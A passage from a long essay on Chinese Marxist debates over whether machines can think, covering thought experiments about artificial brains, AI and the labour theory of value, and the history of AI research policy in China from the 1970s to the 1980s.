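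This claim may be wrong, but it makes clear what to look for. Computers now take in pictures and sound as well as text, and robots can move around the things they observe. If Wei and Peng objected that a camera still delivers only numbers, they would have to explain why that limit matters for a camera but not for the eye, which delivers only nerve signals from a limited number of cells.

A way to tell whether a leap had taken place would also help. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes emergence as the appearance of new properties at a higher level, where a few variables can replace a detailed account of the parts. Temperature and pressure, for instance, can describe steam without a list of what every molecule is doing. By this standard, a sudden improvement in a machine's test scores counts as emergence only if there is also a new and simpler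 way to describe what the machine does. But chess players already find it simpler to say that a program is protecting its queen than to follow its calculations, and few of them think that it has a mind.

Chinese philosophers no longer agree that machines stay on one level. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI"), Yang Qingfeng (2025) compares the development of AI to a rock that has cracked but not quite split, and counts the change from tool to agent as one of the cracks. In *人工智能发展如何抉择* ("How to Choose a Path for AI"), Wei Yidong (2025) proposes a middle state between machines without minds and machines with them. If such a state exists, there may be no exact moment at which a machine starts to think.

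Others treat the question as empirical. *人工智能意识前沿* ("The Frontier of AI Consciousness"; ShanghaiTech University, 2026) finds no firm evidence that current large models have phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience). Xiong would have agreed about these models, but he thought he could rule out consciousness in all their successors too.

### A brain built neuron by neuron

Xiong's position differs from the claim that only living tissue can be conscious, though the two are easy to confuse. His essay quotes a foreign scholar who makes a similar claim, that machines cannot reproduce the brain's activity because they lack the chemical processes peculiar to living bodies. Andryushchenko's argument from metabolism is of the same kind.

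A softer version of the argument appeared in the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2017). An engineer asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. The scholar Yu Hai answered that such beings might work out what people like but, having neither heart nor lungs, could never understand why people are happy or angry, or why they love *Hamlet*. The mention of heart and lungs plays on a Chinese idiom for thoughtlessness and should not be taken too literally. Yu added that nobody could yet foresee whether giving silicon "life" the heart of carbon life would be technically possible. He expected people to choose not to do so, for the sake of their own survival.

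The strict claim about living tissue is at least clearer than Xiong's, because it specifies a condition. But being alive is not enough for consciousness, since a liver is alive. Being a living brain is not enough either. Wei and Peng say that in deep sleep the nerve cells may keep firing, but in disorder, and that consciousness returns when ordered activity does. The tissue is equally alive in both states, and only the pattern of activity has changed. This suggests that consciousness depends on the pattern, though it could still be a pattern that only living tissue can sustain.

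The two views come apart over an artificial brain, and what each implies depends on how engineers build it.

In an essay that appeared in Chinese as *机器真的能思维吗* ("Can Machines Really Think?"), the American computer scientist Peter Denning considers whether a program could make a machine act as a person does. If someone knew how neurons fire and the state of every neuron in a person's brain, it seems that a computer could calculate each neuron's next state and so predict what the person would do. Denning says that nobody could collect enough information in practice, but that in principle a machine controlled by such a program might act as a person does. Xiong would call this a simulation, with the program in place of the circuit and the brain in place of the weight, and the defender of living tissue would agree.

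Or they might build an electronic part for each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons and wire the parts together in the same way. Each part would receive the signals its neuron would have received and send on the same signals at the same moments. Both would again say no, Xiong because the thing is lifeless and never evolved, the other because it contains no living tissue. But the comparison with the circuit no longer fits so well. An electronic neuron sends a signal rather than merely letting somebody calculate what the signal would be, and if the last part in the chain connects to a muscle, the muscle moves. This is more like replacing the steel spring with a rubber one of the same stiffness, since the weight still swings and rings the bell. Functionalists, among them Wang and Ma in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, hold that different materials can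 support the same mind, so they have no reason to object to the electronic parts as such.

The case gets harder if surgeons make the replacement gradually. In 1980 the Canadian psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing the cells of a person's brain a few at a time. Each chip sends the signals its cell would have sent, so the person goes on talking and working as before. Xiong has to say that at some point the thinking stops. He could appeal to a theory of sudden change and compare the moment to the freezing of a pond. But anybody can see that a pond has frozen, while this change would alter nothing the person says or does. That is uncomfortable for a Marxist who thinks that people test their ideas in practice. The defender of living tissue has the same problem, and perhaps a worse one, since nothing in that view explains why the change should be sudden.

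They could both reply that no such chip is possible, because a neuron does more than pass on signals. Wei and Peng note that hormones regulate how excitable the whole network is, and that brain stem activity brings it more energy through the blood. Real neurons also grow and make new connections. A chip that lacked these features would soon send the wrong signals, and the person would begin to behave strangely. This is a serious engineering difficulty, but if engineers overcame it by making chips that also respond to hormones and rewire themselves, the reply would no longer hold.

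Finally, the engineers might make living nerve cells in a laboratory and assemble them into a brain. Someone who holds only that consciousness needs living tissue can accept that this brain might be conscious. Xiong's sentence doesn't settle the question, because the brain meets two of his conditions, being alive and highly organised, but did not evolve. If he says that it cannot think, he denies thought to something that may match his own brain cell for cell, purely because of where it came from. If he says that it can, he gives up long biological evolution as a condition, and the case against the electronic brain rests on its being lifeless.

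## The argument that machines are tools and only people are subjects

Xiong also argued that a computer extends the human brain as a telescope extends the human eye, and that a computer cannot think at all without a person, just as a telescope sees nothing without one. This argument does not depend on what a machine is made of or how it came into being.

Marxists had long described tools this way. In notebooks of 1857–58, Marx called machines "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". Mao compared the telescope to the eye in August 1964, nine months after the date on Xiong's essay, so Mao and Xiong were probably both repeating a common comparison.

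Xiong connects the comparison with the Marxist theory of knowledge, in which a subject is someone who knows and acts, and an object is whatever the subject knows or acts on. He argues that people who say machines think are treating the subject's thought as part of an object that people made. They would have to conclude that thought can exist outside the human subject, which he considers absurd. One of the Soviet scientists he quotes had accepted that conclusion, saying that people cannot think without a brain but can create a brain that thinks without people.

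### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

The argument assumes that only subjects think and that a machine, because people made it, is only an object. The first premise is true by definition, since anything that thinks is to that extent a subject. The argument therefore depends on the second premise. Xiong writes "people (subject)" and "technical devices (object)", but gives no reason for either label. A machine that could think would be a subject, so nobody can know that a machine is only an object without already knowing that it doesn't think.

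That people build machines does not prove that machines cannot be subjects, because "subject" and "object" are roles, and one thing can have both. A patient is the object of the surgeon's work during an operation and a subject again when she wakes up and asks how it went. A machine could be an object for the engineer who builds it and a subject in relation to whatever it investigates.

Xiong's phrase "outside the human subject" also has two meanings. It could mean thought that belongs to nobody, like Hegel's world spirit, and a materialist has good reason to reject that. It could also mean thought that belongs to somebody who isn't human. Materialists have no objection to this in principle. Engels, for example, said that foxes plan. Xiong's conclusion sounds absurd in the first sense, but people who believe in thinking machines only have to accept the second.

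The telescope is a badly chosen example. A guide dog extends the eyes of its blind owner. People bred and trained it, and its owner decides where they go, but the dog is still the one that sees the kerb. A telescope sees nothing because it is a tube with glass in it, and this would be true even if nobody had ever used it as a tool.

On a more modest reading, Xiong warns against the common mistake of crediting tools with what belongs to their makers. An encyclopaedia "knows" the capital of Peru only in the sense that its editors did, and when a computer in 1963 printed a table of shell trajectories, the mathematicians who wrote the program had done most of the thinking. But whether someone has made this mistake depends on how much of the work the makers did in advance, which varies between machines.

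Xiong does not allow for such differences. He says that the more advanced machines become, the more they show the greatness of human labour and wisdom. This credits every achievement of a machine to its makers, so none could count as the machine's own. But a chess champion's wins are her own, even if her father taught her the rules and can be proud of her.

### An observatory that runs itself

Suppose astronomers put an AI agent in charge of a real telescope for a month and tell it to look for exploding stars. On the ninth night, while the astronomers sleep, it notices a point of light that is missing from the catalogue. It interrupts its schedule and asks a second observatory to analyse the light, but that observatory is closed because of cloud. It works out which other telescope could see the same patch of sky before dawn, finds that it must apply for time there, and writes the application.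 By morning it has concluded that the light is an exploding star of an unusual kind and has sent out a notice.

As Xiong says, the telescope saw nothing by itself. But the agent is doing work that an astronomer used to do, so it is hard to describe the agent as just another instrument.

Wang Shuixing, of the School of Marxism at Jiangxi Normal University, replies in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* ("AI and Marx's Labour Theory of Value", 2021) that both the purpose of an AI system's work and the data it works on come from people. Wang therefore considers the system's work only a segment of a human labour process, which looks independent because people control it through a design they made beforehand. Wang adds that no factory is truly unmanned, since even when the shop floor is empty, crowds of engineers work in the control and research centres.

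This is a useful corrective to accounts of machines that need no people. But a junior astronomer who carries out her professor's observing programme also depends on other people for her goal, her food and the upkeep of her instruments, and we don't conclude that the professor does her thinking for her.

Wang could insist that a subject must choose its own final ends, which the agent did not do. The agent would then not be a subject, but it might still think, and Xiong's argument would no longer work. Another of the Soviet scientists he quotes made this point, saying that a machine's lack of purposes is no reason to deny that it thinks.

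In January 2020 a court in Shenzhen ruled that an AI-generated article was protected by copyright, and a Shanghai company had to pay the technology firm Tencent 1,500 yuan for infringing it. Wang Shuixing asks whether this made the software a legal person, and answers that the court only confirmed the rights of the software's owner. That seems correct, but as with the Roman slaves, knowing who owns the software does not tell us whether it can think.

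Some Chinese philosophers now expect machines to cross the line Xiong drew between tools and subjects. Yang Qingfeng distinguishes a technical break, when AI turns from a tool into an agent, from a philosophical break, when a superintelligent agent becomes a subject of knowledge. Chinese philosophers were already disputing in the 1980s whether artificial cognitive subjects were possible.

Describing a tool as an extension of its user also leaves out how the tool changes that user. Zhang borrows a distinction from the scholar Lydia H. Liu between an instrumental view, on which machines merely extend and serve the body, and an interactive view, on which people and machines change each other. In the 1963 children's story about a village robot doctor, the robot imitates human doctors, but Zhang points out that the human doctor who joins by television starts to follow the robot's procedure: if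 A, then B; if not A, then C.

### Value, living labour and a notebook factory

Chinese Marxists also have an economic reason to insist that AI is a tool. According to Marx's labour theory of value, human work determines what goods are worth and is the source of profit.

In Marx's sense, the value of a commodity, a thing made for sale, is the labour time that society needs on average to produce it with normal skill and equipment. A slow carpenter therefore does not make a more valuable table. Value in this sense differs from usefulness, since air is useful but has no value. Living labour is the work people are doing now, while a machine holds stored labour, the past work of the miners, engineers and programmers who made it. According to Marx, living labour adds new value to a product, but a machine only passes on the value it already has, gradually, as it wears out.

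Workers can add more value in a day than they receive in wages, and the difference, surplus value, is the source of profit. Yu Tianyu (2025) explains in *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思* ("Updating Marx's Labour Theory of Value under the Challenge of AI") that Marx called the money a capitalist invests in machines and materials constant capital, because its value reappears unchanged in the product. The money invested in hiring people is variable capital, because it grows.

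In a hypothetical notebook factory, an hour of average labour adds 50 yuan of value and earns 25 yuan in wages. Ten people work eight hours a day with a machine that cost 400,000 yuan and lasts 1,000 days, so it transfers 400 yuan of its value to the notebooks each day. The owner then buys an AI-controlled machine for 2 million yuan, which makes twice as many notebooks with one worker. A later version costs 2.2 million yuan and needs no workers. Both AI-controlled machines also last 1,000 days.

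| Per day, in yuan | Ten workers | One worker with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks made | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Value passed on by materials | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Value passed on by the machine | 400 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| New value from living labour | 4,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Total value | 5,000 | 3,600 | 3,400 |
| Value of one notebook | 5.00 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| Wages | 2,000 | 200 | 0 |
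| Surplus value | 2,000 | 200 | 0 |

The first owner to buy one of the new machines makes a large profit, even though the machines look like a bad investment. Everyone else still needs ten workers, so notebooks still sell for about 5 yuan. The owner with one worker can charge 4.50, take in 9,000 yuan a day, and keep 5,600 after paying for materials, machine and wages. Then competitors buy the same machine and the price falls towards 1.80. Wang Shuixing quotes Marx on this process. Marx says that once machines are in general use in an industry, surplus value turns out to come from the workers who run them, not from the workers they replaced.

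Software does not wear out, but Wang argues that firms scrap a program when their needs change, and that by then it too has passed its value on to the products.

An accountant would probably find a profit even in the factory without workers, and Marx expected this. Yu Tianyu quotes a passage from the third volume of *Capital* about a capitalist who employs nobody but still profits from unpaid labour. Suppose two firms have each invested 10,000 yuan, and the workers of one produce 2,000 in surplus value while the other has no workers and produces none. Investors move their money out of the second firm's trade, its goods become scarce, and their price rises until both firms earn about 1,000. The automatic factory then shares in a surplus that other firms' workers produced. This makes the theory consistent with profitable robots, but it also means that a single factory's accounts can never refute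 it.

### What Marxists think is at stake

Wang Shuixing holds that anyone who accepts that AI can completely replace human labour is rejecting Marx's theory of value, and with it the foundations of classical Marxism. Wang therefore considers a correct understanding of AI important for keeping people's belief in Marxism firm.

Other writers defend the theory in similar terms. Su Ye and Qi Shengqing (2026), in *A Critique of Misinterpretations of Marx's Labor Theory of Value*, argue that AI remains a means of production and that the logic of capital makes machines appear to create value. Cheng Meng (2026), in *On the Commodification of Labor Power*, attacks a "theory of knowledge value", the view that knowledge has replaced labour as the source of value. Cheng replies that knowledge plays a larger part in creating value than it used to, but is not the source of value.

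*Information Fantasies* (Xiao Liu, 2013) recounts that Chinese readers had already met that rival theory in the 1980s, in the work of the Americans Daniel Bell and Alvin Toffler, who wrote that information would replace labour as the source of value. The theory appealed to educated people who had just been told for a decade that manual workers were superior to them.

Some Marxists dispute the claim that machines create no value. Wang Tian'en and Jiao Chenghuan (2025) argue in *The Value Creation of Artificial Intelligence and Its Implication of Labor Value Theory* that earlier machines embodied particular results of human creative power, while general AI embodies creativity itself. They conclude that AI can create value and present this as a development of Marx's theory.

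### Would a thinking machine refute Marx?

In Marx's theory, thought is not enough to create value, even when the thinker is human. A carthorse presumably has some thoughts, but Marx counted working animals among the means of production, so the horse passes on only its own cost, like any other equipment. A father who cooks dinner for his children creates no value in Marx's sense because nobody sells the dinner, but he would create value if he cooked the same dinner as a restaurant employee.

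So value depends on how people produce for one another and exchange the results. Even if a firm owned a machine that could think, Marx's theory would still class it with the horse. To count as a worker, the machine would need to sell its own capacity to work and spend its wages on maintaining itself. Wang Shuixing asks mockingly whether AI will marry, have children, go shopping, demand better pay and start a revolution. Except for the one about marriage, these are reasonable questions about a machine that is supposed to create value, but a machine that did none of these things could still follow a proof.

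But a machine with no thoughts could cause the theory just as much trouble if it did all the work. Wang fears the replacement of labour, and that problem would be the same whether or not the machines had minds.

Even if machines replaced all workers, that need not refute Marx. He expected that workers would one day step aside from production and that an economy based on exchange value would then collapse. Wang quotes the passage about the collapse and predicts that AI may take over all the work people do to survive, leaving them free to do creative work for its own sake. Yu Tianyu considers the extreme case in which no one anywhere works in production. Machines could replace people as producers but not as consumers, so capital would be selling goods to itself, and capitalism would break down. Yu concludes that the theory of value would then have served its historical purpose. Similarly, the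 rules about what a serf owed his lord had nothing left to apply to when serfdom ended, but this did not refute them. Wang seems to treat a theory that no longer applies as if it had always been false.

Wang also infers from current sales that human labour must still be the source of value. If AI had really replaced workers, nobody would have wages to buy the goods, yet firms around the world keep adopting AI and selling what they make. A simpler explanation is that most people still have jobs, and economists who reject Marx's theory can accept that too.

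The theory faces a more serious difficulty, unrelated to AI. In 1982 the American economist John Roemer showed that labour is not the only input that can be treated mathematically as the source of surplus. In a profitable economy that depends on steel, making a tonne of steel uses up less than a tonne of steel, even counting the steel in all the tools and materials, so steel could equally be called the source of the surplus. Marxists can reply that value measures how a society divides up its people's working time, not physical contribution, so steel cannot be its source. But if value is about people's time by definition, we can learn nothing about what happens inside an AI system from the claim that AI creates no value.

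### AI as proof of human powers

In *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”* ("AI and the 'New Confirmation' of Marx's Human Essence"), Wang Shuixing (2022) argues that AI is on the whole a new confirmation of human nature, a more optimistic view than that of the article on value published a year earlier. Wang was replying to the philosopher Sun Weiping, who had described AI as a "new alienation". Alienation is Marx's word for what happens when people's own powers and products confront them as something foreign and hostile.

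Marx located human nature in labour and in the sum of a person's social relations, and Wang argues that AI enriches both. It takes over dull and exhausting jobs, leaving people time for work that needs imagination and feeling. Smartphones and networks give each person far more relations with others. The invention of AI also shows how much human beings can do. Wang admits that AI can alienate people, but blames this on its use under capitalism, and says that AI will end wage labour and the capitalist class, not humanity.

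Much of this is attractive, but some of its reassurances are too hasty. Wang says that people who can create AI can surely create institutions to govern it. But people can start things they can't control. In 1859 a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits, and nobody has been able to control the country's rabbits since. Wang also counts people with implanted chips or edited genes as human, and had already said in 2021 that whether AI surpasses human intelligence depends on how one defines "human", but a flexible enough definition would rule that out whatever AI could do.

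Wang says that a machine may become infinitely similar to a person but will never have a person's social nature or subjectivity. Here Wang is repeating Xiong's bracketed claim, without mentioning the telescope. The idea that machines confirm human powers does not require this claim either. If Engels was right that chemists proved they understood a dye by making it, then a machine that really thought would confirm human powers far better than one that only seemed to think.

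### A brain that belongs to society

Liu Fangxi (2025), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, concedes much more to machines than Xiong did. In *自动社会机械大脑* ("The Automatic Social Mechanical Brain"), Liu treats intelligence as something people produce with tools, and says they have had three: the biological brain, writing and AI. The brain works by itself but belongs to one person. Writing belongs to everyone who can read it, but it cannot draw conclusions by itself. AI draws on what a whole society has written and, like the brain, works by itself.

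Liu sees this as the second half of the industrial revolution. A craftsman's skill used to be his own personal knowledge, and some trades kept it secret. Engineers then used mechanics to break his movements down into simple ones that a steam-driven machine could repeat, so scientific knowledge, which is social, replaced his personal skill. The computer has now done the same to the skill of handling words and symbols.

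Liu has no doubt that computers are intelligent, because they can turn a disorderly mass of information into an orderly product without help. Liu considers this more objective proof than Turing's test, which depends on what a judge believes. But the standard is very low, since a program that alphabetizes a list of names would meet it.

Liu denies that this intelligence could be non-human. Liu argues that human beings are both individual and social, and that AI lacks the individual side but has the social one. AI is therefore human intelligence in a social form, and calling it non-human is a logical mistake. But this shows only that AI came from human beings, which those who worry about non-human intelligence already know. French came from Latin, but an ancient Roman would not have understood it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, is a harder case for Liu because it studied no human games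 and learned by playing against itself. Liu could answer that people still wrote its code and invented Go, but that makes it human in a much weaker sense than learning from human writing would.

The argument has a political purpose. Marx wrote that English workers who smashed looms needed time to learn the difference between a machine and its use by capitalists. Liu thinks that people who fear AI as a new species are repeating the mistake, because they take a social question about who controls the machines for an ontological one about what kind of being the machines are. A worker on an assembly line feels ruled by the line in a way that no peasant feels ruled by his hoe, because the line moves by itself and somebody else owns it. Liu expects the coming conflict to be among people, as AI takes office workers' jobs and a few large companies keep the gains.

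Liu is right to ask who owns the machines, and stories about robot overlords can distract people from that question. But answering it does not settle questions about the machines themselves, which also matter.

### The doctors inside the machine

Liu Fangxi's social brain contains the work of millions of people whom nobody could name. It was easier to say whose work went into expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum promoted in the 1970s. These programs give specialist advice by following rules taken from human specialists. Xiao Liu describes how Chinese engineers took up the idea at the end of the decade, partly because they feared that the knowledge of old practitioners of traditional medicine would die with them. The engineers wrote down the practitioners' experience in ordinary language, studied how they reached decisions, and turned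 the results into code. By the late 1980s the engineers had built hundreds of such systems for medicine, weather forecasting and finding oil.

Enthusiasts pointed out that a program never gets tired or upset, and that copying it is much quicker than training another doctor. Wei Yahua's story "A Curious Case" (1981) is about a court case against such an ideal worker, the robot doctor Fangfang. She decides to cut open a living woman's skull to investigate her headache, and the woman jumps out of a window to escape. When the woman's father calls Fangfang selfish, she answers that she is perfectly selfless, because she needs no food, rest or money and has no family. A lawyer replies that if everyone were like her, humanity would soon be extinct.

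The story puts the robot on trial, but Xiao Liu, whom Zhang quotes, looks at the hidden programmers, engineers and physicians behind such a machine. The telescope comparison suits expert systems fairly well. If the program prescribes a certain herb for a certain fever, someone could in principle trace the rule to the practitioner who supplied it, and the thought behind it was his.

*The Curious Case of a Robot Doctor* (Xiao Liu, 2016) begins with a more recent arrangement, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The service gives small tasks to people online, so that software can use their answers as if another program had supplied them. It is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. If the people stop working, the answers stop too. In Marx's terms, their labour is living, while the old practitioner's is stored in a program that can go on prescribing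 for years after his death.

Anyone who opened the cabinet and found the chess player knew that the machine had never played chess. Finding the practitioners behind an expert system shows that the medical knowledge was theirs, and perhaps that they should have been paid better. But it doesn't settle how to describe a later program that learns from thousands of case notes and correctly treats a patient whose illness none of those doctors had seen.

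## The reopened debate of the late 1970s and 1980s

Chinese engineers began turning doctors' experience into code at the end of the 1970s, only a few years after radical scholars had condemned the field. ChinaTalk's *China's Robotics Dream Began in 1972* quotes some of the attacks on the name "artificial intelligence" from a philosophy of science magazine that circulated among such scholars during the last years of the Cultural Revolution. The critics argued that people cannot make intelligence artificially. If they could, something more intelligent than humans would eventually have to appear, so the name gave idealism an easy loophole.

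Few Chinese Marxists had gone that far, and many granted machines *zhineng*, or intelligence, while denying them consciousness. The magazine's argument is also weak on Marxist grounds. It treats a successor to humanity as absurd, although Mao had predicted one in 1964, and the claim that a material object can be intelligent is not idealist.

The attacks hurt people who mainly wanted better factories. Jiang Xinsong, an automation engineer, spent part of the Cultural Revolution looking after a cold-rolling machine at a steelworks in the north-east. In 1972 he and two colleagues wrote a petition, "On Artificial Intelligence and Robotics", which ChinaTalk considers China's first policy proposal for AI. They hoped to use algorithms to operate factory equipment. The leaders of the Academy of Sciences were sympathetic, but when the three men returned to Beijing in 1973 to look for interested industries,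 many people thought robots belonged in science fiction. When a new political campaign began, their opponents denounced them as pro-Western, and the proposal got no further.

### Mental labour as labour

After Mao's death, the party changed what it wanted from science. At the National Science Conference in March 1978, Deng Xiaoping, who was about to become China's most powerful leader, argued that science and technology are productive forces, meaning things a society uses to produce what it needs. Cao and colleagues note that he mentioned computers, cybernetics and automation in the speech. Deng also counted people who work with their brains as part of the working class.

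Calling science a productive force was about the strongest endorsement a Marxist could give it, because historical materialists believe that productive forces shape the rest of society. It also implied that proving a theorem was labour, like weaving, and Marxists had known since the nineteenth century that machines take over labour.

More than a thousand scientists drafted a plan for the years 1978 to 1985. They wrote that computers had enabled machines to take over some functions of mental labour, as aids to memory, calculation and logical reasoning. Xiong had conceded almost as much in 1963, but spent the rest of his essay explaining why it did not amount to thought. The planners gave no such explanation. Since they still called the machines auxiliary tools, anyone who held the official view of the mind could accept the plan. Engineers no longer had to wait for philosophers to settle the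 older arguments, though nobody had refuted them.

*The Development History of AI in China*, a textbook chapter, records that the mathematician Wu Wenjun won a prize at the conference for a method that lets machines prove theorems in geometry, a kind of reasoning that people admire. The method turns a geometrical statement into algebra, then checks by calculation alone whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

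A simple case is the theorem that the midpoint of a right-angled triangle's longest side is equally far from all three corners. Put the right angle at (0, 0) and the other corners at (*a*, 0) and (0, *b*), and call the midpoint (*x*, *y*). Because it is a midpoint, 2*x* − *a* = 0. It is obviously as far from one end of the long side as from the other, so the machine only has to show that it is as far from the right angle as from (*a*, 0):

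x² + y² = (x − a)² + y²

Subtracting the right side from the left gives 2*ax* − *a*², which equals *a*(2*x* − *a*). Since 2*x* − *a* is zero by assumption, the two distances are equal. Wu's method organises this kind of calculation for problems with many more variables, and sets aside degenerate cases, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

The machine inferred something, and inferring is part of *siwei*, or thinking. It did so without drawing a triangle or knowing what one looks like. Wu later wrote of the "mechanization of mental work", a phrase that describes the achievement well without implying that machines think.

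### An association in Changsha

In September 1981 researchers founded the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence in Changsha and elected Qin Yuanxun as its first chairman. At the founding conference, Yu Guangyuan led a large symposium on how to understand the field. Yu, the philosopher and science official who had explained burning coal to Mao in 1964, was well placed to say what a Marxist could support. He told the participants that AI was an emerging science and that they should actively support it.

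Marxists on either side of the argument about thinking machines could have accepted Yu's remark. But critics had called the field idealist pseudoscience five years earlier, so researchers who wanted to work undisturbed needed a respected Marxist to call it a science more than they needed a theory of the mind.

AI research still met with doubts. The textbook calls the first years of work on expert systems a "difficult starting stage" and says that conditions improved in early 1984, when Deng remarked that the spread of computers should begin with small children and when the *People's Daily* started to report on AI more often. Even in 1986, the council at Tsinghua University discussed *Artificial Intelligence and Its Applications* three times before agreeing to publish it. The textbook calls it the first Chinese monograph on the subject.

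Some of the doubts were economic. China had an enormous supply of cheap workers and mostly made simple goods, so it was reasonable to ask why it needed robots. Jiang argued in a March 1986 article that automation would pay for itself at certain points as industry moved on to better products, and that China should practise by making cheap robots and their parts before then. He also expected labour shortages, especially in dangerous work such as mining. This is a good answer to the objection about wages, but the same dispute could have arisen over any labour-saving machine, so it has little bearing on whether machines can think.

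Engineers also disagreed about whether their systems were intelligent. *Intelligence Science and Intelligent Technology*, an article in a Chinese automation journal, describes sceptics who compared existing systems with people and concluded that the systems were only special software packages. Other engineers expected far too much. The article rejects both attitudes and distinguishes intelligence science, which studies a natural phenomenon found in human beings, from intelligent technology, which develops ways to take over some of their mental labour.

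An engineer who accepts that division can build a system to diagnose furnace faults without claiming that it has a mind. But the sceptics' description of a program as a software package does not show that it cannot think, since a brain can likewise be described as a collection of cells, and it does think.

In March 1986, four scientists wrote to Deng asking for more spending on research, and Deng's son-in-law delivered the letter. Deng approved their request within two days. The resulting 863 Program, named after the year and month of the letter, received more than 10 billion yuan to spend over fifteen years. Its projects included intelligent computers and intelligent robots, and Jiang became one of its seven chief scientists.

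The organisers put robotics under automation, separate from computing and information science, as much of the world did then. This was odd for followers of Engels, who had argued that the hand developed before the brain in human evolution.

Scientists were also safer than science fiction writers. In 1983 the party began a campaign against "spiritual pollution", by which it meant harmful foreign and liberal ideas. Cao and colleagues note that official policy shielded scientists from the campaign, while critics labelled science fiction a pollutant and the genre did not revive until the late 1980s.

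### Can there be an artificial subject?

A small number of philosophers took part in the new discussion. Cao and colleagues found 2,161 Chinese papers related to AI published up to 1990 in the country's main academic database. In a word count based on about 400 papers from 1958 to 1985, "computer" occurs 73 times, "epistemology" 11 times and "cognitive subject" five times. These figures are only a rough guide, because the database is incomplete and its search results vary with the wording. They suggest that philosophers were discussing AI as a problem in the theory of knowledge, as Xiong had earlier.

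Xiong had simply labelled people subjects and machines objects. Anyone who asks whether there could be an artificial cognitive subject, one that knows and acts without being human, no longer takes those labels for granted and must explain what a subject does.

The Marxist theory of knowledge requires a subject to act on something, find out from the result whether its idea was correct, and change the idea if it was not. A program that proves theorems by Wu's method does not meet this standard, since it uses no information from outside its equations. The robot arm that Jiang's team completed in 1982, the first to work on a Chinese assembly line, did not meet it either. It was a "playback" machine, which repeated a movement that someone had guided it through. If the part it was meant to pick up had shifted, the arm missed it.

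A robot that detected the mistake, looked for the part and reached again would come closer to meeting the practical standard, and closer still if its designers left it more to find out for itself. The standard therefore allows for degrees, which fits poorly with a doctrine that strictly separates people from all their tools.

### Qian's science of thinking

Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who wrote *Engineering Cybernetics*, made the most ambitious attempt to study thought within the official philosophy. In 1980 he proposed a science of thinking (*siwei kexue*), which English-language articles usually call "noetic science". P2P Foundation's *Qian Xuesen* describes the field's purpose as finding out how to formalise human thinking for digital computers.

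Lu (2002), in *Qian Xuesen and Noetic Science*, explains that Qian made the new science one of eleven departments of modern science and divided it into three levels: basic science, technical science and engineering. *Qian Xuesen's Contemporary System of Science and Technology and Meta-synthesis* (2001) compares Qian's whole scheme to a matrix, with departments running across and levels running down. In Qian's old field, the levels would be something like physics, aerodynamics and the design of a particular rocket. For thinking, basic researchers would look for the laws of thought, technical researchers would turn them into general methods, and engineers would use the methods to build machines.

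All eleven departments come under Marxist philosophy. According to *Learning from Academician Qian Xuesen* (2001), Qian started from dialectical materialism whenever he studied a problem. The philosophy supports his project, because if thought is a function of the brain, it is a natural process like digestion, and science should be able to discover how it works. His appeal to it could still be a formality, since a prominent scientist in China had every reason to mention Marxism.

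The scheme also protects him from the charge of mechanical materialism, because it gives thinking its own department of science rather than making it a branch of physics. This is in keeping with Mao's view that each science studies what is particular to its subject. A person can also formalise an activity without claiming that the result performs it, as grammarians do when they write down the rules of a language.

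Qian's followers expected some kinds of thinking to be harder to formalise than others. Lu's article deals with abstract thinking, which follows rules step by step, as logic does; figurative thinking, which works with images; and creative thinking, which produces something new.

The triangle theorem shows the difference. The algebraic proof uses abstract thinking. A pupil might instead imagine a second, identical triangle that completes a rectangle. The long side is then one diagonal of the rectangle, and since the two diagonals are equal and cut each other in half, its midpoint must be equally far from every corner. Most people find this more convincing than the algebra, and it takes no calculation. But somebody first had to think of the rectangle, and neither the rules of algebra nor the original picture suggests it.

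In 1980 computers were good at algebra and poor at nearly everything involving pictures. *On Thinking and Simulation Intelligence*, a Chinese computing article, uses Qian's science to look for a way to address this weakness. It divides what the brain stores into sensory images, the sources from which people form images, and language, and looks for a counterpart to each in a machine. In this model, different ways of processing the stored material correspond to different kinds of thinking. The article also uses the model to explain why logic alone achieves little, even in mathematics.

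Qian's scheme is a much better research programme than a flat denial that machines can think, because it identifies what engineers have not yet managed. It gives little help in deciding what machines can never do. Figurative thinking was hard to mechanise in 1980, but if it has laws, and if engineers can build things that follow laws once they are discovered, the scheme gives no reason why machines could never do it. Programs have since learned to recognise and draw pictures, though mostly from examples and not because anyone first worked out the laws of figurative thought.

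A defender of the argument from labour would object that sorting a person's thoughts into kinds leaves out the society in which the person learned to think. But Qian had set out to study *siwei* (thinking), so he could leave the rest of *yishi* (consciousness) to other disciplines.

In Qian Xuesen's later thought, people also kept a permanent share of the work. Qian Xuemin (2002), in *On Qian Xuesen's Theory of Metasynthetic Wisdom*, presents a system in which people and computers think together, drawing on a wide range of knowledge, experience and information. In 1963 Mao had mocked Soviet scholars as "reconciliationists" for wanting something very similar.

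Qian departed from Mao more openly on social cybernetics, the one idea in the Soviet debate that Mao had expressly rejected. According to Wang Hongzhe, Qian proposed a computer network in 1979 for storing and retrieving the people's suggestions, and in the 1980s he extended his methods from missile development to society and law. He and Wu Shihuan defended such uses of technology in a 1984 article. Their argument, which also refutes much of Xiong's essay, was that the proletariat can use the tools and principles of the bourgeoisie, and that Marxists should keep class analysis but stop applying class labels indiscriminately.

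### Reading by ear

Qian was much less cautious about human abilities. In 1979, reports spread that a boy in Sichuan, Tang Yu, could read with his ears. Qian became one of the main promoters of research into such "special capacities of the human body", part of what he called somatic science (*renti kexue*). The State Science and Technology Commission approved a national society for it in May 1987. *Qi and the Problem of Paranormal Phenomena* (2001) reproduces a statement in which Qian and a colleague looked back on eight years of obstacles and detours. In 1988, the geology ministry recruited a woman with a reputation for paranormal powers to attend a university in Wuhan, presumably hoping she could find minerals.

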